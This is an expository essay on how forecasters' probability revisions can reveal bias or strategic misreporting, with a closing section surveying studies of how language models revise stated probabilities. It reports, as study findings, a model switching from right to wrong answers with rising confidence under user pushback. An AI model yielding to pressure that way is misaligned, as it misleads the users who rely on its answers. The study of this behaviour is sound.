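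An employer could make it harder to fake small revisions by counting all revisions in the same direction within a week as one, or by checking whether each revision predicts the next. Accurate first forecasts are harder to fake. If small revisions mostly reflect a good start, an analyst who splits up her revisions will lack the accurate first forecasts that usually come with small ones.

Screening for skill by excess movement can also reward analysts for moving too little. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that excess movement predicted accuracy better when they counted too little movement as a good sign (a correlation of 0.30 with error) than when they penalized departures from the Bayesian amount in both directions (0.23). An employer who used the better predictor would favor analysts who, like Bob, move less than they should.

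## Limits of the tests, and better ways to collect forecasts

A careful employer can look for the pattern an analyst leaves by splitting one revision into five. But some dishonest forecasters leave no pattern, however long their records, so an observer has to collect forecasts differently to find out what they believe.

### A dishonest record that passes

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance. On Monday she receives a private clue that is right 80% of the time. On Friday everyone sees a public clue that is right 70% of the time, and the two clues' errors are unrelated. She is saving the private clue for a client, so she publishes a forecast based only on the public clue.

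If both clues point to the event, her belief rises to 80% on Monday and about 90% on Friday. Her published forecast stays at 50% on Monday and moves to 70% on Friday. By Friday night there are four possibilities:

| Private clue | Public clue | Her belief | Her published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 90% | 70% |
| For | Against | 63% | 30% |
| Against | For | 37% | 70% |
| Against | Against | 10% | 30% |

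None of these forecasts matches her belief. But she is calibrated, because the public clue is right 70% of the time, so the events she puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Her record also has the martingale property. Friday's revision is equally likely to be 20 points up or 20 points down, which adds 0.04 to her movement, and the jump to the outcome adds 0.21 on average. The total is 0.25, which is what an honest forecaster who starts at 50% should average.

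Like the forecaster who kept a rumor to herself, this forecaster publishes the same numbers as an honest colleague who never had the information. Any test that failed her would therefore fail the colleague too.

To pass, she has to hide the clue whether it is good or bad news. If she published the good news and hid the bad, she would say 80% on half of all Mondays and 50% on the rest. An ordinary calibration test would quickly catch this, because the events she left at 50% would happen only 20% of the time.

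Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, worked out how much distortion calibration allows. They imagined an expert who knows the true probabilities and a client who follows her forecasts as long as they are calibrated. In the long run, the expert can merge her true forecasts into vaguer ones if each number she publishes equals the average true probability on the occasions she publishes it. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who says 60% and 40% instead, in the right mixture, passes the test, while one who says 100% and 0% fails.

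This lets a forecaster profit from dishonesty. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever her client buys an asset, and the client buys if she forecasts at least a 60% chance that it will do well. The true chance is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. An honest analyst makes a sale on half the days. A strategic one can say 60% on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and say 20% on the rest. The true chance averages 60% over the days she says 60%, so she stays calibrated and makes a sale on three quarters of all days.

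The client has some protection. Jain and Perchet proved that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as he would have by making the same choice every day. In the commission example, he does exactly as well as if he had never bought anything, so the analyst's information is worth nothing to him.

### Passing without knowing anything

Conversely, a forecaster can fool a test by appearing to know something when she knows nothing. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can ruin her calibration by making it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Their method therefore chooses forecasts partly at random, so that a forecaster with no knowledge becomes calibrated whatever the opponent does.

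Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, gave a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated without knowing the opponent's plan. Suppose the opponent had to reveal their plan first, including the odds of any coins they meant to toss. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day, publish it rounded to the nearest allowed number, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, shows that moving second gives no advantage when both players can randomize. So some random procedure must do just as well when she doesn't know the plan.

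The problem isn't confined to calibration. According to the same survey, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets two conditions:

- It reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods.
- It is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are.

If the ignorant forecaster knows the test and can randomize her forecasts, she passes with the same high probability as the expert, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help, because choosing at random among several good tests amounts to one larger test, which she can also prepare for.

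Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later considered tests that can fail a forecaster at any time but never have to declare that she has passed. A forecaster without knowledge can still avoid failing if the test uses only the forecasts she actually made. A test that also uses the forecasts she would have made if the weather had been different can fail her, but it may take an extremely long time. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, called this field "strategic hypothesis testing".

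These theorems show that suitable procedures exist, but not whether anyone uses them. In Foster and Vohra's proof, a forecaster who chooses among eleven numbers on each of ten days randomizes over 11^1,023 fixed rules. Simpler procedures exist for passing a test of calibration alone.

A forecaster can pass the revision tests with little effort. Suppose she knows only that 30% of events of a certain kind happen, and the questions all resolve on a fixed date. She can publish 30% on the first day and never revise. Her average drift is zero, her movement averages 0.21 as it should, and she has no successive revisions to correlate. She is also honest, since she believes the 30% figure. A good result on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows.

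### Escapes from the theorems

Researchers have found several ways to avoid Sandroni's result by dropping one of its assumptions. The most practical is to compare forecasters with each other. Foster and Vohra described a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes the test, and an ignorant one can't reliably pass it alongside her.

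Suppose an honest colleague has both the private clue and the public one. When our forecaster says 70%, the event happens 90% of the time if the colleague says 90%, and 37% of the time if the colleague says 37%. Her 70% is calibrated overall but badly wrong in both groups, so she fails the test.

A comparative test can work only if at least one forecaster knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that otherwise all the forecasters can pass with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

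Another solution is to limit the theories that the test has to allow for. If people can learn the true process from data, an expert may eventually know enough that new data make little difference to her long-range predictions. When that is so, the observer can ask her to name the date by which she will have learned enough. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues designed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. An observer who uses it has to be confident that the true process can be learned in this way, because the test will fail a true expert whose theory falls outside the allowed class.

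The last way to keep ignorant forecasters from passing relies on their limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which they assumed to be impractical. This shows that faking can take much more computation than testing, but nobody would use a test built from factoring problems to evaluate real forecasters such as economists.

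All of these methods are for catching people who pretend to know more than they do, but the forecaster with the private clue hides what she knows. Even the comparison with her colleague shows only that somebody had better information, and an honest forecaster who had never received the clue would fail it too.

Accuracy scores have the same limitation. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommended judging experts by their Brier scores because anyone can make their calibration error as small as they like. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, our forecaster's score for Friday averages 0.21, and with both clues it would have averaged 0.14. An observer who didn't already know what information the forecaster had would take 0.21 for the score of someone who reads the news carefully, and wouldn't notice that it could have been lower.

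### Why an employer might judge only one prediction

If the person collecting forecasts can't tell from a forecaster's numbers that she is hiding what she knows, he can try to remove her reason for hiding it. A proper score with fixed daily weights does this when she cares only about the score, but often she cares more about a job.

In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) asked how a politician should decide whether to hire an election forecaster after watching her forecast one election and seeing the result. In their basic model, half of the forecasters are good and half are weak. Each month, the forecaster privately receives a clue about which side will win and reports something to the politician. Good forecasters' clues are right more often. The politician wants to hire only good forecasters, but weak ones want the job just as much.

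Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time and a weak one's 60%, and the campaign lasts five months. If the politician could see the clues themselves, he should hire any forecaster with at least four correct clues out of five. He would then hire 74% of the good forecasters and 34% of the weak ones.

But the politician sees only reports, not clues. Suppose a candidate's first three clues favor the left, the right and then the left. If she reports them truthfully, she has to say "left" in both remaining months, even if both remaining clues favor the right, because otherwise she can't reach four for either side. The politician would learn nothing from those last two reports, so his demanding rule would work no better than asking her for a single prediction in month three.

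Deb and colleagues proved that the employer can do no better than ask the forecaster for a single prediction, unless he is willing to make the hiring decision partly at random. He should decide in advance which month to ask in, ask her then which side is more likely to win, and hire her if that side wins.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for the final report. If one answer would get her the job whoever won, she would always give it, and the politician would learn nothing. If one answer could never get her the job, she would never give it. So her answer can matter only if it is treated as a prediction of the winner, where "left" gets her the job if the left wins and "right" gets it if the right wins. Deb and colleagues extended the argument back to the earlier reports and found that any rule under which good forecasters report truthfully either doesn't use the reports or depends on the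 prediction from one particular month.

The choice of month involves a compromise:

| Month of the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 points |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 points |
| 25 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 15.3 points |

Neither kind of forecaster knows much early on, and both work out the answer given enough time. The politician should therefore ask for the forecast when the good forecaster's lead is largest, which is around month five here. Deb and colleagues compared this to setting the length of an exam with one hard true-or-false question. The exam can't separate good students from weak ones if it is so short that everyone has to guess or so long that everyone gets the answer right.

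Even a well-timed prediction is a weak test. Of the forecasters hired after month five, 58% would be good, compared with 50% of the applicants. An employer who can use more than one event could ask for one prediction on each of twenty unrelated questions. If the employer hired everyone who got at least 17 right, it would hire 97% of the good forecasters and 8% of the weak ones. It would not learn whether candidates give honest percentages, because they would only name a side. But this would also keep them from gambling by exaggerating, and their best choice would always be to name the more likely side.

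### Lotteries, promises and bets

The politician can do slightly better by making some hiring decisions at random. For a three-month campaign, Deb and colleagues found that he should sometimes let the candidate choose when to predict. He hires her if she predicts correctly in month two, but if she waits until month three and is right, he hires her with a lower probability (five in six with the numbers above).

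A candidate whose first two clues agree has no reason to wait, because a third clue can't change her prediction. One whose clues conflict can guess now, with a 50% chance of the job, or wait. Waiting gives a weak forecaster a 60% × 5/6 = 50% chance, the same as guessing, but gives a good one a 67% chance. Good forecasters also have agreeing clues more often, so they collect the full reward more often. But the share of good forecasters among those hired rises only from 58.0% to 58.7%.

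The politician can do just as well without a binding promise to follow the simple rule. Suppose everyone expects him to look only at month five. The candidate then has no reason to take care over her other reports and may as well make them at random, in which case he is right to ignore them. However, an outsider who later ran revision tests on those four months of reports would be analyzing noise.

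Forecasters who know that an employer values consistency or small steps in their revision histories will report accordingly. A daily proper score avoids this problem because it rises a little with each gain in accuracy, so every day's forecast matters separately. But hiring everyone whose total score passes some cutoff would bring back the incentive to gamble, because a job is all or nothing.

Deb and colleagues' result also depends on having only two possible outcomes and no payments. If the politician could use bets, he might separate good forecasters from weak ones completely. He could offer the job only to people willing to bet on their first clue, winning $10,000 if it is right and losing $40,000 if it is wrong. On average, a good forecaster would break even and a weak one would lose $10,000, so weak forecasters would stay away if the job were worth less than that to them. But many good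 forecasters would stay away too, because they wouldn't risk $40,000 on a single clue.

### Asking what the forecaster expects to learn

An ordinary proper score elicits today's probability. Here it is more useful to know how people expect their probabilities to change, and *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2018) shows how to pay them to reveal this.

They illustrated the idea with two people about to take a pass-or-fail test, each of whom sees a 50% chance of passing. One expects to have no idea afterward how it went, while the other expects to know for certain. An experimenter offers each of them either $6 now or the right to choose, after the test, between a ticket that pays $10 if they pass and one that pays $10 if they fail. Although their forecasts are the same, the first person expects only $5 from the tickets and takes the $6, while the second expects $10 and waits.

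The same method would have worked on Bob in January. He thought a recession was 75% likely, with a 30% chance that the jobs report would lower his estimate to 50% and a 70% chance that it would raise it to about 86%. Suppose he can have $7.65 now, or wait until February and then choose between $6 and a ticket that pays $10 if there is a recession. If he expected no news, waiting would be worth $7.50, because he would take the ticket. Since he expects the jobs report, waiting is worth $7.80, so he would turn down the $7.65.

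In practice the experimenter would ask Bob to describe all his expectations, rather than offer him hundreds of these choices one at a time. She would then pick one choice at random and give him whichever option his description implies he would prefer, so any lie might leave him with the worse option. Chambers and Lambert proved that this kind of scheme can make honesty strictly best over any number of periods, even though the experimenter directly observes only the final outcome.

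A forecaster who hides private clues would have trouble with this scheme. Before Monday, she should say that her forecast is equally likely to move to 80% or 20%. If it then stays at 50%, her statement is evidence against her. One such Monday could mean that the clue never came, but fifty in a row would be hard to explain unless she sincerely and repeatedly overrated her sources. Answers of this kind can also distinguish forecasters who overreact to news from those who wrongly expect it to be informative, which ordinary forecasts may not do.

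This works only if the forecaster values the payment more than the secret. If her client pays her enough, a forecaster who plans to hide her clue will also hide that she expects one.

People may also fail to understand that honest reporting is in their interest. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a popular scoring rule that rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize, so that dislike of risk shouldn't matter. They told participants the true probability and asked them to report it. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of the reports were wrong. If people misreport a number they have just been told, it is hard to trust their answers about what they will believe next month.

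Payment causes another problem when the forecaster can influence the event. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) notes that earlier researchers discussed the possibility of someone failing a test on purpose to earn more from a prediction about passing it. A manager who forecasts her own project's completion date can influence the outcome, but someone forecasting a recession almost never can.

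### A sealed forecast beside the public one

A simpler idea is to ask Bob for two forecasts. He publishes one as usual and, on the same day, privately submits the other to someone who keeps it sealed until the question resolves. The private forecast earns him money under a proper scoring rule and doesn't affect his reputation.

Strategic and biased forecasters, whose records are otherwise hard to tell apart, should now behave differently. If Bob believes 50% but publishes 70%, his sealed forecast should be 50%, whereas a biased forecaster who sincerely believes 70% will write 70% both times. The gap between the two numbers is evidence of strategic reporting, so the observer doesn't need to know what forecast the available information justified or wait for hundreds of outcomes.

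Bob will see this too, and if he thinks anyone will connect the sealed forecast to his name, he will write 70% on both. The payment gives him little reason to take the risk. If a perfect sealed forecast earns $100 and the payment falls in proportion to the Brier score, copying his public number costs him $4 on average. The organizers would probably have to promise to publish only group results, such as the average gap among forty economists. They could then say how much misreporting there was, but not that Bob was responsible.

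Anonymous surveys are the closest existing thing to sealed forecasts, but they are not encouraging, because forecasters often reuse their public numbers. Deb and colleagues took this to suggest that the public forecasts are truthful, since nobody has a reason to lie anonymously. That is possible, but the forecasters may just have been saving time. Matching numbers are good evidence of honesty only if the forecaster had a reason to think again before giving the second one.

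A sealed forecast also wouldn't help with the people Christiano was mostly worried about. If Bob's wish to look consistent has changed what he believes, he will write 70% in private too, because that is his honest, though biased, forecast.

### Written reasons

An observer can also ask the forecaster to explain each change. Suppose Bob has to name the evidence and say how much more or less likely it would be with a recession than without one. Anyone could then calculate how far his forecast should have moved. To justify stopping at 70%, he would have to understate how strongly the jobs report counts against a recession, and other economists could compare his figure with past data.

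Having to give reasons therefore makes sticky reporting harder, because Bob has to misstate the evidence as well as his belief. It may even reverse his incentive, since a striking piece of news justifies a large revision more easily than a 5-point cut. Forecasting sites where people routinely explain their forecasts can give credit for the explanation as well as the number, so that changing one's mind for a good reason looks like skill.

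A forecaster can still leave out her private clue and explain her 70% entirely by the public one, without writing anything false. People are also good at finding reasons for numbers they chose on other grounds, so a persuasive explanation doesn't prove that the forecaster used that reasoning to reach her number.

Mowshowitz agreed that explanations were part of the solution but doubted that people like Bob would provide them. In a workplace that punishes mistakes, forecasters are safer being vague, because each reason they state could turn out to be wrong. An organization could give no credit for unexplained forecasts, but this works only if it treats honest, well-argued mistakes more kindly than unexplained ones.

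### Christiano's remedies

Christiano was interested in revisions because they can reveal bad judgment sooner than outcomes can. A single recession is weak evidence about whether 75% was a sensible forecast in January. If Bob believes 50% a month later, that is stronger evidence. Christiano therefore thought comparing people's beliefs with their own later beliefs was a more reliable check than comparing them with reality. But once people know that others judge them this way, they have a reason not to change their stated beliefs. He considered three remedies for this problem.

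The first is to stop treating a change of mind as evidence against a forecaster, and to judge all of their forecasts together for accuracy. Mowshowitz objected that this throws away useful information and that other people will still punish Bob for changing his mind. The second objection seems stronger, because an employer can decide to look only at total scores but can't make Bob's readers do the same.

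The second remedy is to predict other people's changes of mind. Alice would state in advance that Bob's forecast will fall, rather than wait for him to come around and then claim credit. She would get credit for understanding where the argument was heading, and Bob would no longer benefit from his reluctance to move if she had allowed for it. Christiano himself said that this wouldn't literally work and could be disastrous for people's reasoning. Bob would control the number that settles Alice's prediction, so he could make her wrong by refusing to move. Alice would also gain more from studying Bob than from studying the economy.

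The third is social disapproval of people who update too slowly. Christiano listed the problems with this one too. If people criticize Bob for moving from 75% to 70%, he may decide not to move at all, which is worse. People would also criticize honest forecasters whose estimates fall gradually because an expected event, or any sign of it, has not yet appeared.

Mowshowitz added that predictable dishonesty is at least easy to correct, because a reader who knows Bob's habits can allow for them. If Bob also tries to avoid looking sluggish, his readers can no longer tell which way to adjust. This is a good argument against casual disapproval, but it is less convincing against a formal test on a long record, where Bob would have to change his habits on hundreds of questions to escape notice.

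Mowshowitz preferred to judge Bob *only* by a logarithmic score or a betting market, and thought that any human judgment added to the score would outweigh it. Failing that, he wanted organizations to value honesty enough to fire people who misreport. His old firm's rule is attractive, but it works only if the firm can detect misreporting, and the forecaster with the private clue would have kept her job there unless somebody found the clue.

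His most troubling point was that a strategic forecaster's best plan may be to leave no record. Bob can avoid giving clear numbers, deny having given them and hope that nobody kept a copy. The people who do publish dated probabilities may then be the more honest ones, and a harsher test would lead even more of the others to be vague. The Good Judgment Project gave volunteers their group's average score for any question they skipped, which was a partial solution because skipping questions couldn't make anyone look better than average.

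## How language models revise their stated probabilities

A language model will usually give a probability when asked, whereas people can avoid being judged by never giving a clear number. Researchers can therefore produce thousands of revision histories and choose exactly what evidence the model sees between forecasts, which they can't do with an economist. Deciding which number counts as the model's forecast is harder, because the different ways of getting one often give different results.

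### Getting a probability from a model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers can also read the model's token probabilities, although most companies keep these private. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about a recession, the probability of "yes" can serve as its forecast. Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share that are "yes". If 14 of 20 answers are "yes", the forecast is 70%. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth signal, the hedging words in the answer.

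Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, compared the first three methods in a game where a model guesses a city from a series of clues. In one comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B stated an average confidence of 71% in its guesses, but only 52% of its repeated answers matched them. When the researchers asked whether each guess was true, the model gave the token "true" an average probability of 88%. Across the whole game, only 19% of its guesses were right.

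These methods measure different things. Repeated answers show how consistently the model gives an answer, so a model with a firm misconception will look certain. A token probability applies to one wording, so it is lower when the model could have expressed the same answer in several ways. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and may reflect writing habits more than any calculation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models often state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates whether the stated number repeats the token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer.

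Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five models and four sets of questions. The answers' average token probability was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the longer prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the token probability or the stated percentage.

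An observer who changed the prompt between two forecasts could therefore record a revision of 58 points even though the model had received no new information. The method and the prompt wording have to stay the same throughout a revision history.

### Does reasoning entrench a belief?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether this reasoning tends to reinforce whatever the model thought at the start. They use "belief" for the confidence that a model's output expresses, without claiming that models hold beliefs as people do. Their test fits the line

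$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{before}}+\text{noise}$$

where *M* is the Martingale Score. If the model's beliefs have the martingale property, *M* should be zero. A positive *M* means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative *M* means that beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether an AI conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. A separate model then read the text and estimated the belief expressed at each stage.

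With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.037, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% should widen by about 2 points in a single step of reasoning. If the gap widened at the same rate in each of ten steps, it would grow from 60 points to about 86.

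Debate gave a different result for forecasting. Twelve of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed clearly from zero. Arguing against a copy of itself may have kept a model from building only on its first answer.

Greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. When models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, those with entrenchment scores near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, while those with entrenchment scores around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The relationship remained when He and colleagues accounted for differences between models and prompts, but they couldn't show it for paper reviews.

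A positive score can also have a harmless cause. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, giving 70% to events that happen 80% of the time and 30% to events that happen 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these forecasts to 80% and 20%, they become more accurate, but the Martingale Score is 0.5. Bob would have a positive score too, because forecasts that lag behind the evidence tend to be too close to 50%. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether a model is reinforcing its first opinion or slowly catching up with evidence it already has.

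### How noisy readings create false violations

The model that estimated the beliefs also made errors. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 with one human evaluator's and 0.72 with another's.

Random errors can make a model seem to revise its beliefs when it hasn't. Imagine a model that believes 70% on half of its questions and 30% on the rest, and never changes its mind. An observer reads each belief twice, and each reading is 10 points too high or 10 points too low, at random:

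| True belief | First reading | Average second reading | Average apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

A line fitted to these changes has a slope of −0.2, so the model appears to overreact. In general, if the errors have variance *σ*² and the true beliefs have variance *V*, a model with the martingale property will have a measured slope of

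$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

which is −0.01/0.05 here. The same errors add 0.02 to the measured movement at every revision, so the excess-movement test gives the same false verdict.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out a correction for each test. For the Martingale Score, they replaced the latest reading with the one before it:

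$$\tilde M=\frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\;b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\;b_{t-1})}$$

The correction works because the error in the older reading is unrelated to the errors in the two readings used to calculate the change. It fails if the observer misreads the model in the same direction every time.

A stray reading makes the belief appear to jump one way and then back. To correct the measure of excess movement, they estimated the noise from these reversals and subtracted it. Real overreaction also produces reversals, so the correction probably removes some of the overreaction too.

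Both corrections were tested on a simulated agent that updated perfectly. Before correction, the agent's Martingale Score was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024 per step, both clearly different from zero. After correction, they were 0.002 and −0.001, and neither was clearly different from zero.

Random errors lower the Martingale Score, so they can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found. These errors may have hidden some entrenchment in the forecasting debates.

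### The limits at 0 and 1

Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near these limits don't cancel out. Suppose a model believes 10%, and the next piece of news is equally likely to move it to 2% or 18%. Its readings are again 5 points too high or too low, except that none can be below zero. The 2% belief produces readings of 7% and 0%, which average 3.5%. The average later reading is therefore 10.75%, although the average later belief is still 10%. Forecasts near 100% seem to drift down for the same reason. Akke and colleagues also simulated beliefs concentrated near the limits, and their corrected scores stayed close to zero.

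Rounding is a bigger problem, because models often give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is 100% certain can never change their mind. A model that goes from 100% to 60% has therefore broken the rule, even if the 100% was a rounded 97%. If the new evidence supports the model's answer instead, its stated probability cannot rise.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found a way around this problem. The study included the recent models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a description of a scene and gave the probability of a statement about it. In separate conversations, it gave the probability after reading one extra sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. Jhang compared the two later answers, so the first answer canceled out. In all 15 setups, the models moved in the right direction on average, and their answers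 were 32 to 58 points higher after the supporting sentence than after the opposing one.

The form of the question changed the size of these movements. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights instead of one number, answers within 5 points of 0% or 100% became less common in every setup. The change in average movement in the right direction ranged from a fall of 13.7 points to a rise of 0.5. Nobody knows how far the sentences should have moved a careful reader, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether the models moved too little or too much.

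### Models that plan experiments

Akke and colleagues developed their corrections to study five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the models searched for the best version of a molecule or chemical reaction. In each of about ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and received the results. A second model then read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination.

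After correction, the models' excess movement was positive and their Martingale Scores were negative in every round. The models overreacted to new data, the opposite of what He and colleagues had found. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the chosen experiments, without using the written reasoning, and these agreed well with the estimated beliefs.

Overconfident starting beliefs could produce the same pattern, since even a correct response to good data would make them less extreme. Beliefs did move about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. But the pattern continued in those later rounds, and it also appeared when the researchers disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals, where the models had no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about.

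The two studies are compatible. The models in He et al. mostly reasoned about information they already had, whereas the models in the other study received new results every round. A model could easily become more confident in an opinion by reasoning about it without new information, and still give too much weight to the latest experiment.

### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

The martingale property concerns only averages. A stricter test would calculate how much each piece of evidence should change the model's stated probability and compare that with the actual change. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, taking all the necessary probabilities from the model itself.

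In one of their examples, a speaker's favorite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence *x*, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the update the model made, and the right side is the update it should have made. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many cases.

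Imran and colleagues calculated the coherence coefficient from 6,460 cases for models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Among the models whose results they tabulated, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

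A high coefficient doesn't mean the updates are large enough. If a model made every update exactly half the required size, its coefficient would still be a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope between actual and required updates, which should be 1. The slope was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the tabulated models. With these slopes, Bob's jobs report would lower his belief from 75% to somewhere between 64% and 68%, instead of to 50%.

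This looks like underreaction, but some of it may be measurement error, since errors in the probabilities on the right side would also flatten the slope. The models were trained only to predict text, without the further training used to make chatbots, so the results may not carry over to the systems people use.

The test also can't detect a model that misunderstands the evidence. If a model thought strong jobs reports were more common before recessions, raising its forecast of a recession after a strong report would be coherent.

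*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to games in which players must infer hidden information. In early rounds, updates read from inside the model were much closer to Bayes' rule than the ones it stated in words. Coherence declined as the games went on.

### The human crowd as a standard

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard instead. Their test, EvolveCast, pairs 203 Metaculus questions with news headlines, giving 1,613 pairs. A model gives one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day the news appeared. The test compares the model's revision with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

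The small models tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the direction of the crowd's revision (up, down or no real change) only 21% to 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Stated percentages and token probabilities did about equally badly.

Part of the error came from subtracting one noisy forecast from another. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model's accuracy rose to almost 49%. The models also gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible revision was about 10 points, and they could not report a change of, say, 3 points.

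Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models updated too cautiously. They had good reason not to judge each revision by the final outcome, since a forecaster who says 60% on good evidence isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. But the crowd's revision, which they used instead, is a doubtful standard.

The crowd saw everything that happened between the two dates, while the model usually saw one headline. A model that revised its probability less than the crowd did may therefore have been right. But giving the larger models all the collected headlines didn't help them, so missing news can't fully explain the smaller revisions.

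The right revision also depends on the starting forecast. News that doubles the odds of an event should move a forecast of 50% up by 17 points, but a forecast of 10% up by only 8. If the crowd starts at 50% and the model at 10%, the model's smaller revision will look like caution even if both revise perfectly.

Like the economists' average forecast, the crowd's forecast can move too little even if every member updates correctly. A model that copied the crowd's revisions exactly would also move too little.

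### Conversations and debates

A model's confidence can change during a conversation even when it receives no new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its token probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift violated the martingale property, which requires that the model's own repeated answers not change its probabilities on average.

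Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested something similar in their guessing games by replacing a useful clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. In the city game, the probability Qwen2.5 72B gave that its answer was true rose by about 15 points after the empty exchange. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether the clues so far were *sufficient* to identify the city, its probability fell from 14% to 3%, as it should have.

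Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested the effect of user pushback by following each answer from Llama 3.1 8B with a message meant to get it to change that answer. The typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew by 10 to 20 points, depending on the set of questions. In 23.7% of the cases where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

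These figures describe a model's confidence in its current answer, which can change from one report to the next. If a model is 80% confident that the answer is Paris and then 90% confident that it is Lyon, its probability for Paris has fallen from 80% to at most 10%, even though its reported confidence has risen by 10 points. A revision test therefore has to follow the probability of one proposition throughout.

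Debates avoid this problem, because each side keeps forecasting whether it will win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and, after every speech, privately asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

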